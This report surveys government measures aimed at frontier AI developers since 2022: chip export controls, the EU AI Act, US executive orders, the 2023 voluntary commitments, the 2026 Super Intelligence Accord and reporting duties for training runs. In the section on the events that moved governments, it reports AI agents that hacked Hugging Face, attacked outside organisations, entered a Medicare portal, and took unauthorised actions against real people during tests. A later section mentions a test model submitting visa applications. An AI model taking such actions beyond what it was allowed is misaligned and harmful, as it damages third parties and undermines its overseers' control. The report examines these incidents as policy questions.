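# Government instruments directed at frontier AI developers since 2022

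## Why governments began to act on frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Since October 2022, governments have tried to influence these companies with pledges, reporting duties, tests of unreleased models, export controls, purchasing rules, statutes, and investigations under competition and consumer law. This report calls any such measure an "instrument", whether it is a voluntary pledge or a fine. The United States accounts for a large share of these instruments because most of the leading developers are there. The European Union matters because its AI Act binds developers in every member state, while Congress has passed nothing comparable.

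Many of these measures use a few technical terms. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

Lawmakers favor training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability because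 developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of it. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 relies on classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities instead of a compute threshold.

### What governments want to protect

The first reason was security, which meant keeping advanced capabilities away from rival states and protecting a government's own computer systems. For example, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that since 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department has required licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Without such a rule, a Chinese developer that cannot import a chip can rent one in a third country.

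Safety means preventing harm, whether from people who misuse a model or from a model that acts outside its instructions. The main binding safety instrument is the EU's AI Act. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner in charge of technology, described some of the Act's duties to reporters in Lisbon. Developers of very capable models must have outside experts test them, keep monitoring them once they are on the market, and report incidents to the Commission.

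Competition authorities have a narrower worry that a few large technology companies will control the market through their money and data centres. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships with one another.

A national technological lead became a prominent aim in January 2025, when Trump signed an order that made American "global AI dominance" official policy. This aim can conflict with promoting competition, which involves giving small firms a chance in an open market. Officials focused on the lead could accept a market dominated by a few large firms, provided they were all American.

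A single instrument often has several of these aims. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is one example. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and global leadership in one sentence. The order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 30 days to begin work on defending military and civilian government systems. It also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including powerful AI models where appropriate.

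The same order set up a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order's limits reflect concern for the national lead. The opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and a later clause says that nothing in the review authorises a mandatory licence.

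The review may affect competition, although the order does not list competition among its aims. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that leading companies agreed to the detailed framework at the White House on 4 August 2026 and that the administration does not plan to publish it. Her sources say that it excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Some smaller labs fear that customers will move to closed models that look "government-approved". Others point out that a company trying to catch up benefits from having one fewer requirement to meet. Outsiders cannot determine which effect is larger because the text is secret. The exclusion is also odd on security grounds, because the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are, on Nolan's account, the ones that worry Washington most.

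### Where the power comes from

Developers have supplied part of the argument for involving governments. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites capabilities that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the shape of federal rules, but it is clearly right about classified intelligence. Such knowledge does not give governments authority over a company, however, and they have drawn that authority from sources that vary considerably in strength.

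A pledge is the weakest kind of government instrument in law, because signatories can walk away and outsiders have very little to take to court. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A pledge may still gain some legal force over time. The law firm Arnold & Porter argues in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that commitments like the Accord can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. This would likely happen through negligence cases, in which judges consider what careful companies in the same trade were doing.

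An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It takes effect at once and lasts until that president or a successor revokes it. President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A company cannot sue over its treatment under the June 2026 order on the basis of the order alone, because the order creates no enforceable rights, according to its closing provisions in the Federal Register.

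Presidents also face limits on what an executive order can do. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Butler is an advocate, but the usual constitutional rule supports him. Federal law normally pre-empts, or displaces, state law only through an act of Congress or a rule based on one. The president seems to have accepted this limit by sending the task force to the courts.

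An agency rule can bind companies directly because Congress has delegated that power to the agency by statute. The rule stays in force under a new president until the agency repeals it, which usually requires public notice and a comment period, and risks a lawsuit from anyone the repeal hurts. Export controls are an important exception for AI. Congress exempted them from most of these procedures, so the Commerce Department can act very quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department issued its rule on overseas data centres on 16 November 2026 and that the rule took effect three days later.

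Statutes are the hardest instruments to make and usually the hardest to undo, since only the legislature can repeal one, though a court can strike it down. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In Washington, Representative Lori Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November 2026, four months after she and a Republican colleague introduced it.

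Statutes can change too. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement. According to Broadband Breakfast, Butler's group thinks the replacement removed many of the original law's safety and testing requirements.

Governments also buy AI, and their contracts can set terms that no legislature has voted on. Those terms bind only the seller and end with the contract, and usually only the seller or a rival bidder can contest them. Contracts can still give governments a lot of leverage over developers. In early 2026, a dispute over contract terms led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its own and its contractors' systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

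### The events that moved governments

The first major instrument came before ChatGPT. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. ChatGPT led millions of people to use a frontier model themselves, and regulators who had not dealt with chips faced questions about misuse, privacy and false information. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, and the White House obtained its first voluntary commitments from developers that July.

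DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to the best American reasoning models on mathematics and programming tests, and DeepSeek let anyone download the weights. The release raised questions in Washington about whether the chip controls were working and how large the American lead was. Trump had already campaigned on repealing Biden's AI policy, so R1 probably strengthened a course he had chosen before he issued his order on AI dominance three days after the release.

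The link between event and instrument is clearer for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from the public. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, notes that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for public release and that the model partly inspired a draft executive order on AI safety. The White House postponed that draft in late May, after inviting executives to the signing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

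Cameron calls the result a fundamental shift from a hands-off policy. That fairly describes the administration's attention but overstates the change in law, since developers may decline the review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, would disagree. He told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Whether he is right depends on whether a company can refuse the White House in practice, which the text of the order does not show.

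In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) had entered real systems during tests. OpenAI revealed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that Anthropic said Claude had attacked three organisations. Agents also entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

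Meta became the third major developer to report a breach, in early August. Irregular, the outside firm involved in the test, said that the cause was a badly configured test environment, as in Anthropic's cases, and that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment. This distinction affects who is to blame, but it matters less to the company whose systems a model had altered. The UK government's AI Security Institute also counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own evaluations in July, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan adds that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, and that it traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours.

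In these cases, the harm came from the developers' own tests, in some cases with models that nobody outside had used. Most earlier thinking about frontier models overlooked this risk because it assumed that the danger begins when the public or a hostile state gets hold of a model. A review that opens 30 days before release may well start too late to catch harm from internal testing.

Governments also found that they knew less than they had assumed. Virkkunen told reporters that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, but a spokesperson would confirm only the requests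 for information. In Washington, the signatories of the Accord met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to announce controls against models that enter technical systems "in unexpected ways".

Voters had also become a source of pressure by then. Lau and colleagues note that more than half of respondents in an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterms said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several of their incoming committee leaders have promised investigations.

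### Main instruments, October 2022 to December 2026

The last column refers to companies. An executive order can bind every federal agency and still leave a developer free to ignore it.

| Date | Government | Instrument | Stated aim | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Export controls on advanced chips for China | Security | Yes |
| March 2023 | Italy | Data protection authority's temporary order against ChatGPT | Protection of personal data | Yes |
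| July 2023 | United States | Voluntary commitments to the White House | Safety and security | No |
| August 2023 | China | Interim measures on generative AI services | National security and the public interest, alongside development | Yes |
| October 2023 | United States | Executive Order 14110, with a duty to report large training runs | Safety and security | Reporting duty only, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
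| November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models | Safety | No |
| January 2024 | United States | FTC orders for information on AI partnerships | Competition | Yes, as a duty to answer |
| August 2024 | European Union | AI Act enters into force | Safety and fundamental rights | Yes, with fines for general-purpose models from August 2026 |
| January 2025 | United States | Executive Order 14179 on AI leadership | National lead | No |
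| September 2025 | California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Safety | Yes |
| December 2025 | United States | Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws | National lead | No |
| Early 2026 | United States | Supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic | Security | Yes, though Anthropic challenged it in court |
| June 2026 | United States | Executive Order 14409, with a voluntary review of covered frontier models | Security and national lead | No |
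| September 2026 | United States | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Safety | No |
| November 2026 | United States | Commerce Department rule on chips in overseas data centres | Security | Yes |
| December 2026 | European Union | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images | Protection from misuse | Yes |

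## Voluntary pledges to the White House, 2023 to 2026

A voluntary pledge is a published list of things that companies say they will do. The White House has obtained two short, broad pledges from frontier developers: a set of commitments under President Biden in 2023 and the Accord under President Trump in September 2026. Neither put a government body in charge of checking compliance or set a penalty for breaking the pledge. A company that breaks a pledge risks bad publicity and worse relations with officials, but it faces a legal penalty only if it has also broken an existing law.

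Consumer protection law is the most likely legal means of enforcing a voluntary pledge. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and the FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2011 the FTC used this power to charge Facebook with telling users that they could keep their information private and then letting others see it. A broken safety pledge could lead to a similar case, because signatories often repeat their pledges to the public. OpenAI, for instance, published the 2023 commitments on its own website in *Moving AI governance forward*.

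Arnold & Porter warns companies that sign such commitments that regulators and private parties could bring claims over unfair or deceptive practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, could also act if a public company's departure from its pledge amounted to a material misrepresentation.

Such cases would be hard to win. Nobody has defined "robust" controls, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a company's controls fell short. A company that changed course could reply that it had intended to keep the promise when it made it. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and few people choose a chatbot based on how its developer protects the model's weights. Even a successful first case usually ends in an order about future conduct, with fines only if the company later breaks the order. A regulator would have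 a much better chance against a specific false statement, such as a company's claim that it had hired an outside auditor when it had not.

### The commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI became the first companies to sign the pledge. Its text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), contains eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust.

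The first commitment is red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it could do. Companies promised to do this themselves and to bring in independent experts before major public releases. The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, bias, what a model could do with software tools or physical systems, and whether it could copy itself. The second commitment is to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. A company could meet most of this second commitment by joining a forum with other developers.

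Two commitments concern security. Companies agreed to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, which meant limiting access to staff who needed it, storing the weights securely and running a programme to detect insiders who might steal them. A company that publishes its weights, as Meta often did, does not break this promise. Companies also agreed to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, for example by adding AI systems to the bounty schemes that many already ran for software bugs.

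The watermarking commitment has more exceptions than the others. Companies promised to mark audio and visual content from their systems, or attach a record of its origin, so that users could tell that a machine had made it. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. The commitment does not cover text, content that people can easily distinguish from reality, or the default voices of AI assistants. It also applies only to systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark.

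The last three commitments cover public reports on each significant new model, research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where a commitment in the July text mentions particular models, it applies only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, this means a company had promised very little about any model it released that was slightly weaker than the best rival model.

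Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares a new model with the company's own best model instead. This suits companies behind the frontier, since the commitments now cover each improvement on their own work. The September text is looser in other ways. Testers need to consider a risk only where it is relevant to the model's capabilities and use. Red-teaming and information sharing must also be consistent with "contractual obligations", which gives a company some room to limit its promise through the contracts it helps to write.

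Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, and Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025 did not cancel the commitments, so they nominally remain in effect.

### How well the companies kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on the eight commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, such as whether a company had "a robust insider threat detection program". A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, and 0 if they did not. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator.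 They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Extra time probably explains little of that gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues think the commitments fitted the first group's business better. For example, a commitment to protect model weights has little relevance to a company that mostly uses other developers' models.

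Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments by either of the paper's two figures, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The figures differ because the paper lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero but gives it 100% in the table of scores. Palantir's score changes the overall average by less than one percentage point.

The average for rewarding outside reporting was little better, at 34.4%, and half the companies scored zero. Watermarking had the highest average, 92.2%, but this is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models automatically received full marks. The eight that made such models averaged 83.9%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government, both for agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) test their models.

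A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have scored zero on something it did. Apart from the commitment on public reports, the companies had never promised to publish what they did. They also have a good reason not to disclose how they protect their weights, since the details could help a thief. The low score for weight security is therefore weak evidence of poor security and stronger evidence that outsiders could not assess it. Some companies could have disclosed more, because at least one company had published evidence for each of the three security indicators.

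The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Every company received the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies would do anyway to sell them. The study cannot show how much of the good behaviour was due to the pledge.

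Wang and colleagues recount an earlier check that reached similar conclusions by a different method. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on information sharing and public reporting.

Wang and colleagues concluded that future pledges should make clear what counts as success and suit each company's role, and that companies should publish enough for outsiders to verify compliance.

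### The Accord of September 2026

The Accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is shorter than the 2023 text, with one page of commitments and one of signatures. According to the long quotations in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
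2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who makes a separate assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor and sees that the company deals with what they find.

Mascellino links the phrase about hacking to that summer's agent incidents.

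The third layer, outside auditing, could change the most because frontier developers do much of their own safety testing. An outsider with real access could find problems that the company had missed or preferred not to see. How much an auditor finds will depend on its access and the standard it applies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

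Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Of the six companies, only xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments, although it had signed separate safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

Several people at the meeting did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's chief executive Lisa Su, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had all signed in 2023. The missing signatures of Microsoft and Amazon matter most, because both companies train their own large models and run other developers' models in their data centres.

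Companies that never signed the Accord may still become subject to its terms, including through supply agreements. The Accord states that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should have the four layers. Arnold & Porter expects that customers could write the Accord's terms into contracts and that insurers could come to treat them as normal practice.

The Accord's four layers had no dates, but the signatories accepted some when they met officials on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor and announcing the controls also covers the internal team. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027.

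The promise about the board is weaker, because the companies say only that they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. The order of the dates is also awkward, since an auditor could start work a month before the company has settled the minimum standards to audit against. Still, checking whether a company has hired an auditor or held a board meeting is much easier than checking anything in the 2023 text.

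### Executive Order 14434 and the new name for AI

On the day of the signing, Trump also issued Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, which nobody has shown to exist. The order applies the term to everything US law already calls artificial intelligence, including quite simple software.

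Arnold & Porter considers the immediate effect on companies very small. The order places no duty on private parties, carries no penalty and leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged. But under the order the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms, so the firm advises companies to watch their wording in proposals and filings to federal agencies. Trump went further on social media on 8 October, writing that the White House regards people who keep saying "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY", though he named no penalty.

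Another part of the order, which calls for a legal definition of "super intelligence," could matter more. The president's science and technology assistant had 60 days, until late November, to propose the definition and to advise whether it should replace the definition of AI in current law. Several statutes apply only to whatever meets the current definition, so replacing it could exempt some products from those laws or bring new ones under them. Replacing the definition would require an act of Congress.

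### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. On 4 October he announced the resulting group, the "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Four officials lead it. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the chair, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is a vice chair. The others are Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in January 2025, and Scott Kupor, who took over the federal government's personnel office later that year.

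The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), this began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The Force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the Accord.

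Michael's task is to build a system through which developers report incidents, so that the government gets early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. This would fill a gap in the Accord, whose four layers send reports only as far as the company's own board. The Force's first case, in which a test model at Anthropic had submitted visa applications, shows why officials want to hear about incidents quickly.

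The leaders of the Force warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". It is unclear what they could do about a company that ignored them. The Force cannot make binding rules for companies unless Congress gives it that power. Stan adds that, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg, participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting.

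The Force still has some leverage because its leaders hold other offices. Michael helps run a department that buys AI, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. A developer that wants government contracts or early warning of foreign hacking has good reason to stay on friendly terms with both. That pressure could work quite well on companies that sell to the federal government, but it depends on the officials' priorities, and a court would have little to review.

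### The two texts side by side

In the table below, "none" means the subject does not appear in the Accord's four layers. Five of the six signatories also made the 2023 commitments and have not formally withdrawn them, so the two lists overlap for those companies.

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Models | New models stronger than the industry's best (July) or the company's own best (September) | Frontier models |
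| Timing of checks | Mainly before public release | During training and deployment |
| Outsiders' role | Independent experts help with red-teaming | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| Models that enter other systems | Tool use is one topic for red-teaming | Controls should stop models from doing so |
| Model weights | Limited access, secure storage, insider-threat programme | None |
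| Responsibility inside the company | A general promise to empower trust and safety teams | A checking team and a board committee |
| Information sharing | With governments and other companies | Companies meet to set standards |
| Reports to the public | For each significant new model | None |
| Watermarks on audio and images | Yes | None |
| Bias, privacy and children | Yes | None |
| Future law | Commitments last until regulation replaces them | It "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time |

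The Accord's controls begin during training, which is an improvement on the 2023 text. That text allowed a company to postpone its red-teaming until just before a public release, too late to prevent harm from its own earlier tests.

The Accord also follows two of the three lessons that Wang and colleagues drew more closely than the 2023 pledges did. It is aimed at companies that train frontier models, so it does not ask companies such as Adobe or Salesforce for things that make no sense for them, and it specifies who inside a company should be responsible. It does worse than the 2023 pledges on the third lesson, that outsiders should be able to verify compliance. The 2023 companies promised public reports on their models. A researcher repeating the compliance study on the Accord could confirm that an auditor and a board committee existed, but might never see the auditor's findings.

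### Are the companies regulating themselves?

Trump told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms: press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves.

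Critics think that companies racing to develop AI cannot police themselves. Alex Pascal, who heads the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. He argues that a developer keeps the profit if it takes a risk and wins, while much of the damage from a bad outcome falls on other people. A promise does not change that incentive, but liability does, by making the developer pay for more of the harm. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, said that the consequences of incidents like the summer's hacks would get worse as models improved. AP also noted that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they agreed to.

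The administration replies that the country would lose its lead under regulation. In the June 2026 order, as printed in the Federal Register, Trump attributes American leadership to the industry's talent and his refusal to "stifle this innovation". Pledges are also flexible, since developers can try different ways of controlling their models and keep the ones that work, while a statute might lock in a method that is out of date within a year. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university as Jia, thinks the Accord was meant to balance innovation with regulation, and he includes safety work in the innovation that needs room.

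Flexibility is a good reason to let companies choose their methods, but a much weaker reason to let them decide whether outsiders learn the results. Listed companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law makes those audits compulsory, auditors work to common standards, and a federal board inspects the audit firms. The Accord includes an auditor and a board committee, as that system does, but lacks the legal requirement, common standards and inspections that keep auditors honest when a client is unhappy.

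The record of the first pledge also partly supports the critics. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in the compliance study, but both later disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. Keeping most of the 2023 promises did not prevent this. However, nobody wrote those promises with such incidents in mind, and the Accord's first layer addresses them directly.

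Not all signatories treat the matter as settled. Zuckerberg called the Accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Amodei, standing with the same group at the White House, said the risks were very real and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

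## Duties to report large training runs to the US government

The companies that made the 2023 commitments could choose what to tell the government about a model they were still training. On 30 October 2023, three months after the first of them signed, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies building very powerful models or very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, and no federal duty to report training runs has replaced it.

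### Why Biden used a defence law

Biden needed a statute to demand information from AI companies. Congress had passed none for AI, so he used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed early in the Korean War to make sure that American industry could supply the armed forces. The Act is best known for letting the government require companies to fill its orders first. It also lets the president require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer, but the possibility of prison might concern its executives.

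In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department explained how this law applies to AI. It said that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI models, so the government needs to know how many American companies are building the most capable ones. The government also needs to know whether those models are reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone, and how easily an enemy could disable or manipulate them.

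The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, contrasts the Act's Cold War purpose with the order's aim of addressing societal harms such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs. This is a fair point about the order as a whole, which also dealt with civil rights, privacy and labour unions. It is a weaker objection to section 4.2, the part that used the Act, because the tests named there concern biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. It is harder to say whether a law about military supply can support permanent reporting on a mostly civilian technology, and no court ruled on that question before the order was revoked.

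### Who had to report, and what

The duty applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. The official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

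Companies had to report on three subjects:

1. Their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers.
2. Who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them.
3. The results of red-teaming, and what the company had done about any problems it found.

NIST, the government's standards body, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any red-teaming results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had never tested its model for self-replication had no results to report on it.

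Under a separate duty, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. This included cloud companies that trained no models of their own.

The order also directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. This part relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

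### The thresholds

Under the order, a model's training compute determined whether the duty applied. The thresholds were provisional, and Commerce was to set new ones and keep them up to date. In September 2024 it proposed changes, which the table shows alongside the original thresholds.

| What the threshold covers | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
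| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Network inside a cluster | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No limit |

The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (strings of DNA or protein), probably because a specialised model can become useful for designing a pathogen with far less training than a chatbot needs. ESM3, a protein model released in June 2024 by the American company EvolutionaryScale, exceeded this lower threshold. The company reported using about 10^24 operations to train it.

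The cluster threshold equals the combined theoretical speed of roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard training chips of the time, which each perform about 10^15 operations per second. Training runs reach perhaps 40% of a cluster's theoretical speed. At that rate, a cluster at the threshold would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Dropping the single-location condition would have mattered a good deal because developers had begun to link data centres for training.

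### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, processed in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, because the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

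Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is a little over a third of the general threshold, so the company would not have had to report the model. The same model would have reached 10^26 if trained on about 42 trillion tokens. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N should count only the parameters in use.

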